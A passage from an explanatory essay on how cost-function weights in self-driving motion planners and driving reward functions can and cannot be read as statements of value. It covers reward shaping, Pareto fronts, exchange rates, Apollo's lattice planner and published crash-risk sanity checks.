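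This explains why collinear terms can make a tuned planner unstable, as Fan and colleagues warned. The test drives determine the combined weight well but provide little information about how to divide it between the terms, so slightly different data can lead a tuner to divide it quite differently. This may also partly explain why the BMW optimisers' results differed, since a car that drifts from the lane centre usually has a heading error too.

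In real driving, the relationship between cost terms rarely holds everywhere. *Tuning and Costs Analysis for a Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Said, Talj and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner with separate cost terms for distance from the centre of the reference lane and for sideways safety. In an empty lane, both terms are lowest at the centre. When obstacles narrow the road, the lane term is still lowest at the lane centre, but the safety term is lowest in the middle of the free space. Weightings that were interchangeable in the empty lane now put the car in different positions.

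### Terms that depend only on the start and end

A cost term can also add the same total to every route that reaches the destination. Suppose a planner earns 0.1 points for every metre it gets closer to its destination and loses 0.1 points for every metre it gets further away. If the trip starts three kilometres away, every route that arrives earns 300 points, however long it takes, because the car regains any points it loses on a detour. Raising the reward and the penalty to 10 points a metre raises every total by the same amount, so it doesn't change which route is best.

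Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general version for reinforcement learning. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state s. Whenever the system moves from state s to state s′, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting (γ = 1), the additions over N steps are

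(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N−1)) = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, leaving only those of the first and last states. All the available trajectories start from the same state, so if they also end at the same potential, the additions can't affect the choice. Researchers call this potential-based shaping and use it to give a learning system more frequent feedback without changing what it should learn. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that the additions must sum to zero around any closed loop, or the system could collect points by going in circles.

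Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, potential-based additions are the only ones guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour. When the environment is known, other changes can preserve it too. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises every change to a reward function that leaves the best actions in a given environment the same. Besides scaling and shaping, these include changes that make inferior actions better or worse, as long as they remain inferior.

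A motion planner, however, compares plans that last a few seconds and end in different places, rather than complete trips. If one plan ends 20 metres nearer the destination than another, a reward of 0.1 points a metre separates their scores by 2 points, and a reward of 10 points a metre separates them by 200. The progress weight, which made no difference over the whole trip, may therefore determine whether the car overtakes. Skalse and colleagues state that the potential must be zero in any state where the process ends, and that comparisons between fragments of a trajectory can reveal a potential that complete trajectories would hide. The engineer can restore the cancellation by subtracting the potential of each plan's last state from its score. MPC cost functions commonly include a term for the last state.

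### Working backwards from a control law

Control engineers faced the same problem decades before researchers began to infer rewards from behaviour. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started with a control law, a rule that turns measurements into control inputs, and looked for all the cost functions it minimises. For linear systems with one control input and a quadratic cost, he derived conditions that a control law must satisfy to be optimal for at least one such cost.

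A car's position in its lane gives a simple example. Let y be its distance from the lane centre, v its sideways speed and u its sideways acceleration, which the controller chooses. Engineers call this system a double integrator, because integrating the acceleration twice gives the position. Suppose the controller minimises the integral, over all future time, of

q₁y² + q₂v² + u².

The standard solution is u = −k₁y − k₂v, with gains k₁ = √q₁ and k₂ = √(q₂ + 2√q₁). With q₁ = 1 and q₂ = 2, this gives u = −y − 2v. If the car is one metre left of centre and not drifting, it accelerates to the right at 1 m/s².

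Adding a cross term, 2m·y·v, to the cost function, where m is a weight, does not change how the car drives. Because v is the rate at which y changes, 2yv is the rate at which y² changes, so its integral is the final value of y² minus the initial value. A controller that brings the car to the centre makes the final value zero. The new term therefore adds −m·y(0)² to the total cost whatever route the car takes back, and both gains stay the same. An observer who saw the cost function might still give the cross term a sensible meaning, since with a positive m it penalises drifting away from the centre and rewards drifting back.

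A similar trick changes one of the original weights. The rate of change of the product yv is v² + yu, so adding this expression to the cost also changes the total by only a constant. The cost becomes y² + 3v² + yu + u². The weight on sideways speed rises from 2 to 3, and u = −y − 2v is still the best control law.

Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that if the cost can contain products of the state and the control input, every linear feedback law for a linear system is optimal for some quadratic cost. For the car, one such cost is (u + k₁y + k₂v)², which is zero whenever the controller follows its rule, even if the rule takes the car off the road.

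Without such products, the claim that a controller minimises something rules out more controllers. In the example, a law with gains k₁ and k₂ is optimal only if the speed weight is q₂ = k₂² − 2k₁. For u = −y − v this would be −1, so no cost with non-negative weights on y² and v² makes that law optimal. A car that follows it swings past the centre before settling. The as-if reading therefore has little content until its defender restricts which utility functions the car may be maximising.

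### Driving that no weighting produces

A planner can't make some reasonable choices, whatever its weights. Suppose it adds only two weighted terms, delay and closeness, and has three candidates: a tight pass with terms (0, 10), staying behind with (10, 0), and a slow pass with a moderate gap, (6, 6). Someone could sensibly prefer the slow pass, since each of the other options is worse on one term, but no weights would make the planner choose it.

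With positive weights w₁ and w₂, the slow pass costs 6w₁ + 6w₂. For the planner to choose it, that must be no more than 10w₂, the cost of the tight pass, and no more than 10w₁, the cost of staying behind. Adding the two conditions gives 12(w₁ + w₂) ≤ 10(w₁ + w₂), which is impossible, so an engineer who wants the slow pass can't get it by adjusting the weights.

A choice is Pareto-optimal if no alternative improves one cost term without worsening another, and the set of all such choices is the Pareto front. Minimizing a weighted sum finds only the parts of the front that bulge towards zero cost. It misses the hollows, which can appear when there are several ways around obstacles, because the cost term for closeness is then no longer convex. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, demonstrated this with a robot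 that had to get past two obstacles while keeping its path short and staying far from them. Many good compromises passed between the obstacles, but the weighted sum found only a small fraction of these.

Wilde and colleagues propose replacing the sum with a maximum, so that the cost of a trajectory is its largest weighted term (plus a tiny sum to break ties). In the example with two terms and equal weights, the slow pass costs 6 and the other options cost 10. This method can reach every Pareto-optimal choice. It is harder to compute for planners that search a network of points, but in tests with 2,000 points, a faster version with a limited search found nearly optimal paths in under half a second. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) calculates that with n terms, the trajectory the weighted sum selects can have a largest weighted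 term up to n times that of the best trajectory. In the example, the ratio is 10 to 6, and it approaches 2 as the slow pass gets closer to (5, 5).

Strict priority is even harder to express. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) shows that when trajectories vary continuously, no method of combining the terms into one number can reproduce a rule that minimises one term and uses the next only to break ties. For example, with the earlier cost w₁x² + w₂(x − 1)², a planner that gave the first term strict priority would choose x = 0, but minimising the weighted sum gives a position above 0 for any positive w₂.

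Researchers differ on how much the missing choices matter. *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009) cites Mitchell and Sastry, who acknowledged the limitation but reported that it had caused no problem in their experiments. The 2009 paper treats it as more serious because Pareto fronts in optimal control often have breaks. Even an occasional gap matters if the weights are read as values. If the engineer's favourite is in a hollow, the final weights describe the engineer's second choice, and the weights alone don't show this. Changing the terms can help when no choice of weights would select the favourite. Squaring both terms turns the three options into (0, 100), (100, 0) and (36, 36), and with equal weights the slow pass then wins because its total is 72, while the others total 100.

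### Why some planners seem insensitive and others switch abruptly

Published results seem to conflict on how much the weights matter. Said and colleagues call their planner robust to changes in the weights, while Suryana and colleagues warn that small changes can abruptly switch the chosen trajectory.

Said and colleagues simulated a Renault Zoe with 50 random weightings of five terms: smoothness, consistency with the previous plan, distance from the reference lane, safety ahead, and safety to the side. The weight on smoothness ranged from 5% to 40% of the total. With all 50 weightings, the car slalomed around two stationary obstacles 15 metres apart in one scenario and overtook a vehicle moving at 40 km/h in another. In a longer drive with a tight passage and several overtaking manoeuvres, it succeeded with 46. All four failures had a weight below 10% on sideways safety and above 30% on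 the reference lane, so they occurred where those two terms favour different paths.

"Robust" here means that the car finished and, in the final tests, kept its acceleration below 0.4 g. The driving still varied with the weights. In the slalom, the cars were up to about ten metres apart after the same time, and some had braked more and accelerated sideways at over 4 m/s². Overtaking began earlier or later. The planner sorts its candidates by whether the road ahead is clear before it applies any weights, which probably explains why small safety weights did little harm in the simpler scenarios. The researchers had also already excluded weightings that gave unreasonable trajectories in preliminary simulations.

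Suryana and colleagues compared only four trajectories for a car behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road with double solid lines: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. With equal weights for the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist, the small-gap overtake scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. The researchers then found the highest-scoring trajectory for every combination of weights. Staying behind wins when the policymaker has a large weight, the small gap wins when the driver does, and the large gap wins when the cyclist does. The medium gap, which they describe as balancing the driver and the cyclist, never wins outright. It may lie in a hollow of the front, like the slow pass, or another option may be better for all three people.

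Both findings follow from the same geometry. The space of weights is divided into cones, and the driving decision is the same throughout each cone and changes only at a boundary. In the cyclist example with c = 1, the car still passes the cyclist when p rises from 1.1 to 2.9, even though the weight more than doubles. When p rises from 2.9 to 3.1, the car stays behind the cyclist instead. Suryana and colleagues report both effects, since they note that a change in the weights may leave the decision unchanged.

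The effect of crossing a boundary depends on how much the neighbouring trajectories differ. Said and colleagues' candidates are parallel curves spaced across the road, so the next-best candidate is often only slightly to one side. Their planner also replans ten times a second, so it has many chances to adjust. Suryana and colleagues' candidates differ in whether the car overtakes at all. The choice of measure also matters, because checking only whether the car finished misses most of the switches that a map of winners would show. Said and colleagues cite an earlier planner that used differently shaped candidates and was very sensitive to its weights.

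Numerical optimisation over a continuum can also produce nearly the same solution across a wide range of weights. In one of their 2023 experiments, Wilde and colleagues planned for a car on a three-lane road beside a human-driven vehicle, with cost terms for heading, lane position, speed and distance to the other vehicle. They sampled 200 random weightings and found only 22 distinct solutions, counting two as distinct if their cost terms differed by more than a small threshold. Using a weighted maximum of the terms instead gave 29. The 2009 paper on optimal control describes the same pattern, in which evenly spaced weights often produce very unevenly spaced solutions.

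### What more scenarios can and cannot settle

Each new scenario divides the space of weights differently, so two weightings that agree in one scenario may disagree in another. Suppose the car from the cyclist example comes up behind a parked van. It can wait, with terms (5, 0, 0) for delay, discomfort and closeness, or pull out, with terms (0, 1, 2). Waiting costs 5 and pulling out costs c + 2p. With the weights (1, 0.1, 4), pulling out costs 8.1, so the car waits. With (1, 1.5, 1.6), pulling out costs 4.7, so the car pulls out.

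If the engineer approves only of pulling out, the weights must also satisfy c + 2p < 5, which removes about half of the triangle of weights that produced the wide pass. Said and colleagues similarly narrowed their weights as they moved from easier scenarios to a harder one. They cut the range for smoothness and consistency to 5–10% and the range for the reference lane to 5–15%. All 50 new weightings then completed the drive that had caused the failures.

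Removing an option tests the weights equally well. Cars with weights (1, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 1.2) both take the wide pass. If a solid centre line rules out the wide pass, the car with a closeness weight of 2 stays behind the cyclist, as before. The car with a weight of 1.2 squeezes past, because the tight pass has a cost of 5.8 and following has a cost of 7. Tests on roads where a wide pass was always possible would not reveal this difference.

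The method of Wilde, Kulić and Smith is designed to make these cuts. The software shows the operator two paths, and the operator's choice rules out, or makes less likely, the weights on one side of a flat boundary. Because people answer inconsistently, the software assigns a probability to each equivalence region instead of discarding regions after one answer. Even so, an operator who wanted different behaviour on different weekdays would appear erratic, because the cost function has no term for the day. In a related study, *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019), the questions stop when all the remaining weights give the same path, which settles the robot's path for this task but leaves a region of possible weights.

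Inconsistent choices can help identify the underlying reward. If people make more mistakes when two trajectories are close in value, the frequency of their mistakes reveals how far apart the values are. Skalse and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a known pattern of errors, such choices reveal more about the reward than perfectly consistent choices, which reveal only an order. They add that real people are unlikely to follow the assumed pattern exactly.

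However many drives the observer records, they can't determine the overall scale of the weights or the weight on anything that never happens. If a hard constraint keeps the car off the pavement, for example, no recording can show how heavily the cost function would penalize driving there. Recordings can put a lower bound on the weight of an exact penalty, but not an upper bound. When terms always change together, the observer can learn only their combined weight. Recordings of complete trips also can't reveal a potential that cancels between the start and the destination.

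Skalse and colleagues also show that when an action can have several outcomes, moving cost from one outcome to another changes no decision as long as the average stays the same. Suppose a hard brake leaves the car either safely stopped or skidding. An observer who sees only when the car brakes can't tell a high cost for skidding from a higher cost for braking in general, unless the chance of a skid varies. On an icy road, where skids are more likely, two cost functions that led to the same decisions on dry roads may lead to different decisions about whether to brake.

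## Does a weight state how much safety is worth in comfort or time?

A weight multiplies a cost term, and the term may rise quickly or slowly with the thing that people care about. Suppose the source code has a weight of 8 on closeness to a cyclist and 1 on delay. An observer who reads these weights directly, instead of inferring them from recordings, still can't conclude from them alone that safety counts eight times as much as time.

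### From weights to an exchange rate

Let t be the delay in seconds and g the gap to the cyclist in metres, and suppose the planner minimises

J = w₁t + w₂c(g),

where c is a closeness term that falls as the gap grows. If the gap widens by a small amount dg, the cost changes by w₂c′(g)dg, where c′(g) is the slope of the closeness term at that gap. An extra delay of dt adds w₁dt. The total stays the same when the two changes cancel, which happens at

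dt/dg = −(w₂/w₁)c′(g).

This is the exchange rate between time and clearance. In general, the exchange rate between two terms is the ratio of their weights times the ratio of their slopes. In this example, delay has a slope of 1.

The table shows how much delay offsets an extra 10 cm of gap under three plausible closeness terms, with the weights fixed at 8 and 1. Each delay is calculated from the slope of the closeness term at that gap, so it is exact only for small changes.

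| Current gap | c = 2 − g | c = (2 − g)² | c = 1/g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.8 s | 2.4 s | 3.2 s |
| 1.0 m | 0.8 s | 1.6 s | 0.8 s |
| 1.5 m | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 0.36 s |
| 1.9 m | 0.8 s | 0.16 s | 0.22 s |

The amount the planner would trade for 10 cm of gap varies by a factor of 20 across the table, although the weights never change. Conversely, if the engineer measures the gap in centimetres instead of metres, the weight on the squared term has to fall from 8 to 0.0008, but every exchange rate in that column stays the same.

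An exchange rate can reasonably vary with the gap. Many people would wait longer for an extra 10 cm when the gap is half a metre than when it is a metre and a half, and the shape of the closeness term can represent this. So on the literal reading the planner has exchange rates, but they depend on the whole cost function and the current situation. An observer can calculate the rate from the weights and units alone only in the first column, where both terms are linear.

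### Why "importance" needs a range

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's decision analysis textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) warns against reading weights as degrees of importance. In their method, the analyst scales the utility of each attribute from 0 at the worst level under consideration to 1 at the best, and multiplies it by a weight. The weight measures the value of going from the worst level to the best, so it depends on the two levels chosen.

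Suppose a passenger would accept five seconds of delay for each extra metre of gap. If the gap can range from 1 to 2 metres and the delay from 0 to 10 seconds, the full improvement in the gap is worth 5 seconds and the full improvement in delay is worth 10. If the weights must add up to 1, they are ⅓ for the gap and ⅔ for delay. If the delay can never exceed 2.5 seconds, the weights become ⅔ and ⅓. The weight on delay has gone from twice the weight on the gap to half of it, even though the passenger would still accept five seconds of delay per metre.

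Analysts who want meaningful weights therefore ask about specific improvements. They might ask someone to imagine the tightest gap and the longest delay and say which they would fix first. "Is safety more important than time?" is a much worse question, because nearly everyone will say yes and the answer doesn't determine a number.

Engineers do describe weights as importance. The Baidu patent *Method to evaluate trajectory candidates for autonomous driving vehicles (ADVs)* (Zhang and Xu, 2021) states that the weights "adjust for an importance" of each cost relative to the others. One version of its safety cost is the inverse of the shortest distance to an obstacle, and its comfort cost is the sum of squared jerk over the segments of a trajectory. If an engineer divides the same smooth trajectory into twice as many segments, the comfort cost roughly doubles while the safety cost hardly changes.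 Comfort then has about twice as much influence, although no one decided that it was more important.

The software may also apply a different weight from the one a user enters, as happens when Autoware's ranker normalises its metrics. Code in Nav2, navigation software for mobile robots, divides a cost weight by 254 before using it.

A reward function for the CARLA driving simulator is an extreme case. Knox and colleagues report that it gives 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the increase in collision damage, which is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Read as an exchange rate, this makes the worst possible damage as bad as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. If the damage scale ran to 100,000, the same weight would make the worst damage as bad as losing two metres, which is still strange but 100,000 times as much.

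### Does the value of a gap depend on speed?

Even with good units and ranges, weights can misrepresent preferences if a weighted sum is the wrong form for them. Keeney and Raiffa call attributes mutually preferentially independent when trade-offs between some of them never depend on the levels of the rest.

Preferences about driving easily fail this test. A passenger might accept one second of delay for an extra 20 cm of gap when the car passes a cyclist at 15 km/h, but four seconds at 60 km/h. No sum of separate terms for delay, gap and speed can represent both preferences. When two trajectories pass the cyclist at the same speed, their speed terms cancel, so under the sum the extra gap is worth the same delay at 15 km/h as at 60 km/h.

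The engineer can fix this by combining speed and gap in one term. If v is the speed in km/h, the term v(2 − g) with a weight of ⅓, alongside a weight of 1 on delay, makes a metre of gap worth 5 seconds at 15 km/h and 20 seconds at 60 km/h, which are the passenger's two rates. The cost function is still a weighted sum, but the weight of ⅓ is no longer the value of a metre of gap, which now depends on speed.

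Gambles require a stricter condition, called additive independence, under which only the odds for each attribute separately can matter. Consider two gambles about how the car will pass the cyclist:

- a 50% chance of passing fast with a tight gap and a 50% chance of passing slowly with a wide one
- a 50% chance of passing fast with a wide gap and a 50% chance of passing slowly with a tight one

Suppose a car passing a cyclist faces two gambles. The first gives even odds of a pass that is both fast and tight or one that is neither, and the second gives even odds of a pass that is only fast or only tight. Fast passes and tight gaps are equally likely in both. If speed adds 4 to the cost and tightness adds 6, the expected costs are ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 and ½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 5, so adding the two costs scores the gambles the same. Most cyclists could tell them apart, because only the first includes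 a fast, tight pass. Adding an interaction cost of 5 when both happen together raises the first gamble's expected cost to 7.5 and leaves the second at 5.

Knox and colleagues give a simpler case in which an additive function fails. Suppose a drive succeeds only if the car arrives and doesn't crash. The drive is worth 0 if the car crashes but still arrives, avoids a crash but doesn't arrive, or crashes and doesn't arrive. An additive function that gives 0 to all three outcomes must also give 0 to a successful drive.

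They also warn about overlapping attributes. If a cost function penalises both collisions and repair bills, it counts damage to the car twice, and neither weight alone gives the full penalty for that damage. They suggest separating the overlapping part or removing it from one of the terms, though they acknowledge this isn't always easy.

### Apollo's 5 and 10

If the default weights of Apollo's lattice planner were read as degrees of importance, they would imply that Baidu's engineers care twice as much about a smooth ride as about avoiding a collision. This planner generates candidate motions along the road and across it separately, then scores them in pairs. The Chinese blog post *Lattice Planner规划算法权重* reproduces a list of defaults that it attributes to Apollo's settings file, with a weight of 5 on longitudinal collision and 10 on lateral comfort.

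The formulas for the two terms rule out this conclusion. According to *Apollo Lattice Planner学习记录*, a set of study notes on the planner's code, the collision term starts from a closeness value for each moment of the plan,

closeness = exp(−d²/2σ²), with σ = 0.5,

where d is the distance in metres between the car and a buffer zone around the obstacle, measured along the road. Closeness is 1 at the edge of the buffer, 0.61 half a metre outside it and 0.14 one metre outside it. Anywhere inside the buffer d is 0, so closeness is 1 whether the car stops just short of the obstacle or drives into it. The collision term averages these values and can never exceed 1. The comfort term is the highest sideways acceleration in the plan, in m/s², and the formula puts no such limit on it.

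With the reported weights, the collision term adds at most 5 points to the total, as much as a peak sideways acceleration of 0.5 m/s². Moving half a metre to one side over 20 metres of road at 36 km/h takes about 0.72 m/s², which adds 7.2 points. Taken literally, the cost function penalises this gentle manoeuvre more than a collision.

But the two terms hardly trade off in this way. The collision term depends only on how far along the road the car is at each moment, so moving sideways doesn't reduce it. The planner can trade one term for the other only by changing speed, which affects both the distance to the obstacle and the force of any sideways movement.

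The study notes also describe an objective term that combines the gap between planned and desired speed with a reward for distance. This term has a reported weight of 10, so driving 1 m/s below the desired speed for the whole plan loses about 0.91 points. If the desired speed is 80 km/h and a lorry ahead is doing 50, a car that slows early to the lorry's speed loses about 7.5 points for its lower speed alone. A car that carries on at 80 km/h into the back of the lorry loses at most 5 points for the collision and none for speed, so the crash gets the better score.

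A separate check prevents the collision. The planner sorts the pairs of motions by cost and combines the lowest-cost pair into one trajectory. It tests that trajectory against the acceleration limits, then checks whether the car's outline would ever overlap the enlarged outline of any relevant obstacle. If the trajectory fails either test, the planner discards it and tries the pair with the next lowest cost. The first trajectory to pass becomes the plan, so the car slows down behind the lorry even though crashing has a lower cost.

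The weight of 5 therefore affects much less than its name suggests. It only influences how much distance the car keeps when choosing among plans that the check accepts, and this influence varies with the distance. If the distance stays constant throughout the plan, an extra 10 cm is worth about 0.06 m/s² of peak sideways acceleration when the car is half a metre outside the buffer, about 0.003 m/s² when it is 1.5 metres outside, and nothing when it is inside the buffer.

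In some situations the implied value of safety even has the wrong sign. The planner combines the moments by dividing the sum of the squared closeness values by the sum of the values. A plan that enters the buffer for one moment and otherwise stays far away has a collision term of 1. If the plan also spends ten moments one metre outside the buffer, the term falls to about 0.5, because the mildly close moments bring down the average. The second plan therefore has a lower collision term even though it stays near the obstacle for longer. This is a side effect of the averaging formula and can't have been intended as a statement about the value of safety. It matters little as long as the planner drives well.

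### How many crashes does a reward accept?

Some functions really do put a price on crashing, and it can be calculated. Suppose a drive earns +1 for arriving, −10 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. If the probability of a crash is p, the expected value of setting out is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p.

This is positive whenever p is below 1/11, so a car that maximised this function would set out even if its estimated chance of crashing on the trip were one in twelve.

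The tolerance depends on all three numbers. If staying parked is worth −1, perhaps because it strands a passenger, driving is worthwhile up to a crash probability of 2/11. The tolerated crash rate per kilometre also depends on the length of the trip. At the 1/11 threshold there are ten successful trips for each crash, so if each trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, the threshold is one crash every 105 km. For it to be one crash every 1 million km, the penalty would have to be about 100,000.

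Knox and colleagues applied this calculation to published reward functions for systems that learn to drive by trial and error. They studied ten of the 19 papers in their review in detail, often with help from the papers' authors. The 2023 journal version of their paper sets out eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first five identifies a flaw, and failing any of the last three is a warning.

| Sanity check | Result |
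|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage a manner of driving instead of measuring results? | 13 of 19 papers |
| Does it rank trajectories differently from people? | 7 of 9 preferred crashing halfway to staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | all 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver has |
| Does the trained system exploit a loophole? | no catastrophic case, one subtle one |
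| Does the reward leave out something that matters? | all 10 |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | no count reported |
| Did the researchers tune it by trial and error? | all 8 whose authors described their process |
| Is the description of the task incomplete? | 9 of 10 |

Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the estimate for drunk teenagers would count as acceptable. That estimate is rough because it was made by multiplying the crash rate of 16- and 17-year-olds by a published figure for the effect of alcohol. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, to which road-safety standards don't apply. Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. These limitations are unlikely to account for a 2,000-fold difference.

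In one of the rewards, from a 2019 paper by Jianyu Chen and colleagues, the car earns points every tenth of a second. The points equal its speed in m/s, up to 5, and it earns fewer if it goes faster than that. It also loses 0.1 points each time for the time taken. It loses 10 points for a collision, which it can earn back in about two tenths of a second at 5 m/s (18 km/h).

In practice the deterrent is stronger than the explicit 10-point penalty, because a collision also ends the drive. A car with 20 seconds left at 18 km/h loses about 980 points by crashing, nearly a hundred times that penalty. This loss shrinks as the car nears its destination, and just before arrival only the 10 points remain. The collision weight alone therefore doesn't show how many points a crash loses in this function either.

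These researchers very probably did not want cars to crash that often. Trial and error better explains their weights. All eight teams that described their process said they had adjusted the weights or the terms until the system learned to drive acceptably. Early in training a learner crashes constantly, and if the penalty for crashing is very large, the best thing it can learn is to stay still. Zhang and Xu describe a similar problem in planning. A stationary car would satisfy the safety and comfort criteria, so they add a target speed for the planner to follow.

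Knox and colleagues discuss this objection to their test and answer that researchers can start from a better driver, or begin with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. They add that the penalty that makes a learner drive well depends on how well it already drives, but a statement of what people want from a car shouldn't. By this standard, most of the published weights were calibration settings. The finding doesn't directly apply to hand-written planners, which Knox and colleagues didn't review and which often have a separate collision check.

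One proposal is to express every outcome in money, which would make the weights real exchange rates. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so cutting the risk of one death by one in 100 million is worth about 12 cents. If an extra 10 cm of gap cut the risk by that much, and an hour of the passenger's time were worth $20, the car should accept up to 21 seconds of delay for it. The risk reduction from 10 cm and the $20 are both invented, and the former would be hard to measure. But someone could dispute each number on its merits without running the planner, which isn't possible with a weight that came from tuning.

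### When hard constraints remove the trade

A defender of hand-written planners can argue that implied crash rates are irrelevant if a hard constraint removes every trajectory that hits something. The planner then never trades a collision against a delay, so the collision weight in its cost function has no effect. Apollo's lattice planner works this way. Apollo's *QP-Spline-ST-Speed Optimizer*, which documents another part of the project, similarly describes speed planning as minimising a quadratic cost under constraints, with the aim of a collision-free and comfortable speed profile.

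This reply works well for collisions that the planner can foresee, but it is weaker when predictions are uncertain. Suppose the planner expects an oncoming van to slow down, and pulling out would save 3 seconds. The trajectory passes the collision check because it avoids the van's predicted path. If there is a 2% chance that the van won't slow down and the cars will collide, pulling out is worthwhile only if a crash is no worse than 150 seconds of delay. The car's behaviour therefore implies a trade-off between crashes and delay, although no weight in the planner specifies it.

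A constraint also involves a tradeoff between safety and time, because somebody has to choose the width of the buffer, and a wider one means more waiting behind cyclists. The Lagrange multiplier from the school example measures this tradeoff. Replacing a penalty with a hard limit therefore moves the tradeoff from the weight to the width of the buffer. The width may be easier to discuss, because an engineer can picture a metre and a half.

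The implied rate matters most when every option is bad. If no candidate passes Apollo's checks, the lattice planner tries a set of backup trajectories that brake at fixed rates of up to 4 m/s². If these fail too, it reports that no feasible trajectory exists, and the weights are of no further use. *Post Collision Analysis-Based Vehicle Action Optimization for Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, a Baidu patent application (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2019), considers a car that can no longer avoid hitting something and uses a cost that represents potential damage. A constraint against collisions can't rank the options in that case because they all violate it. If such a cost function gave harm to a cyclist twice the weight of harm to a parked car, that factor of two could decide which one the car hit.

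## How far do the weights correct for the planner's own errors?

Engineers choose weights for a planner that makes mistakes, so a weight can be far from what anyone values even if it has sensible units and a well-shaped cost term. The planner may mispredict other road users, plan too few seconds ahead, use a simplified model of the car or miss the best trajectory. Engineers can often compensate for such a fault by changing a weight, which then reflects both a preference and a correction.

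### Multiplying probability by severity

Suppose a car approaches a parked van, and a pedestrian may step out from behind it. Slowing down would delay the car by 2 seconds. The car's makers consider hitting the pedestrian as bad as 1,000 seconds of delay, a figure far too low for a real car but chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. If the true probability of a collision at full speed is 0.01, the expected harm is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 seconds, and the car should slow down. If the predictor's estimate is 0.001, the calculated harm is only 1 second, and the car keeps its speed. Raising the collision weight to 10,000 brings the calculated harm back to 10 seconds, and the car slows down again.

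The driving depends only on the product of the weight and the predicted risk. An observer who sees the car slow down can't tell whether it has an accurate predictor and a weight of 1,000, or a predictor whose estimates are a tenth of the true risk and a weight of 10,000. Anyone who read the second weight as a measure of what the makers value would conclude that they cared ten times as much about pedestrians as they do.

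If somebody then fixes the predictor but leaves the weight at 10,000, the car slows down for any risk above 1 in 5,000, although its makers wanted it to do so only above 1 in 500. A single weight also can't correct an error that varies. If the predictor's estimate is a tenth of the true risk beside parked vans but correct at zebra crossings, a weight of 1,000 is too low beside the vans and a weight of 10,000 is too high at the crossings.

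### Planning too few seconds ahead

A short horizon can distort the weight on progress. Suppose overtaking a slow lorry takes 2 seconds and costs 4 points in discomfort and closeness. After that, the car gains one unit of progress per second compared with staying behind. A plan that covers H seconds includes H − 2 seconds of this gain, so with a weight of w on progress, the planner overtakes only if

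w(H − 2) > 4, or w > 4/(H − 2).

For the car to overtake, the weight must exceed 1.33 if the horizon is 5 seconds, but only 0.5 if it is 10 seconds. If an engineer sets the weight to 1.4 for the 5-second horizon and later doubles the horizon, the car becomes much more aggressive. It will overtake at up to 11.2 points of discomfort and closeness, compared with 4.2 before.

Suppose people value progress at 0.2 points per unit, and the lorry will be in the way for 30 seconds. Overtaking is worth 0.2 × 28 = 5.6 points, so they would want the car to overtake. With a 5-second horizon, the planner overtakes only if the engineer raises the weight to nearly seven times what people think progress is worth. But then the car also overtakes a lorry that is about to turn off in 5 seconds, when overtaking is worth only 0.6 points to people. The two situations are identical within a 5-second plan, so no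 weight produces the right choice in both.

Engineers can instead add a terminal cost, which estimates the cost of everything after the plan ends. If it credits the first overtaking plan with 5 points for the remaining 25 seconds, the planner overtakes with the weight still at 0.2. The terminal cost must then distinguish between the two lorries.

### Better driving from a different cost function

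Jain, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control*, tested such corrections in a driving simulator. They defined good driving with a "true" cost function, then searched for other weights on the same terms that would give a lower true cost over the whole drive when the planner used them. The planner looked 5 time steps ahead in drives of 15 or 20 steps. For each scenario, the search tried 85 weightings and kept the best.

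In the first scenario, a slower car is ahead. Changing lanes is better over the whole drive, but a 5-step plan includes the cost of crossing the lane line and too little of the benefit. The search found weights that penalise staying in the centre of the current lane, although the true cost function has no lane preference. With these weights the car changed lanes, and its true cost fell by 86%. The researchers also tried a learned terminal cost, which deals with part of the horizon problem. It reduced the true cost by 60% with the original weights and by 80% with altered weights, so altering the weights still helped.

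In the second scenario, the fault is in the solver. The car has to move into the right-hand lane, but another car is in the way. The best plan is to slow down, let the other car pass and then move over. The solver misses this plan because it starts from a single initial plan and gets stuck in a local optimum. The search fixed this by lowering the penalty for collisions and raising the penalty for being far from the right-hand lane, which reduced the true cost by 24%. On the literal reading, the planner now has a weaker preference against collisions than its designers do, yet it drives better by the designers' own measure, which penalises collisions.

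In the third scenario, a slow car ahead straddles two lanes, and its driver is equally likely to choose either. The self-driving car's planner replans as it drives, but it calculates each plan as though the car would follow it to the end, so it can't allow for choosing a lane later. With the true cost function, the self-driving car brakes and picks a lane arbitrarily. With altered weights that penalize driving along the lane line less and losing speed more, it keeps its speed until the other driver has chosen, then takes the free lane. This reduces the true cost by 49%.

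Jain and colleagues built each scenario to expose a particular fault, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary roads. The improvements did carry over to 24 new starting conditions, although in the third scenario the search needed more than five training examples to beat the true cost function consistently. The experiments show that a planner can drive worse with a cost function that matches exactly what people want than with one that doesn't.

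### The best actions from a wrong model

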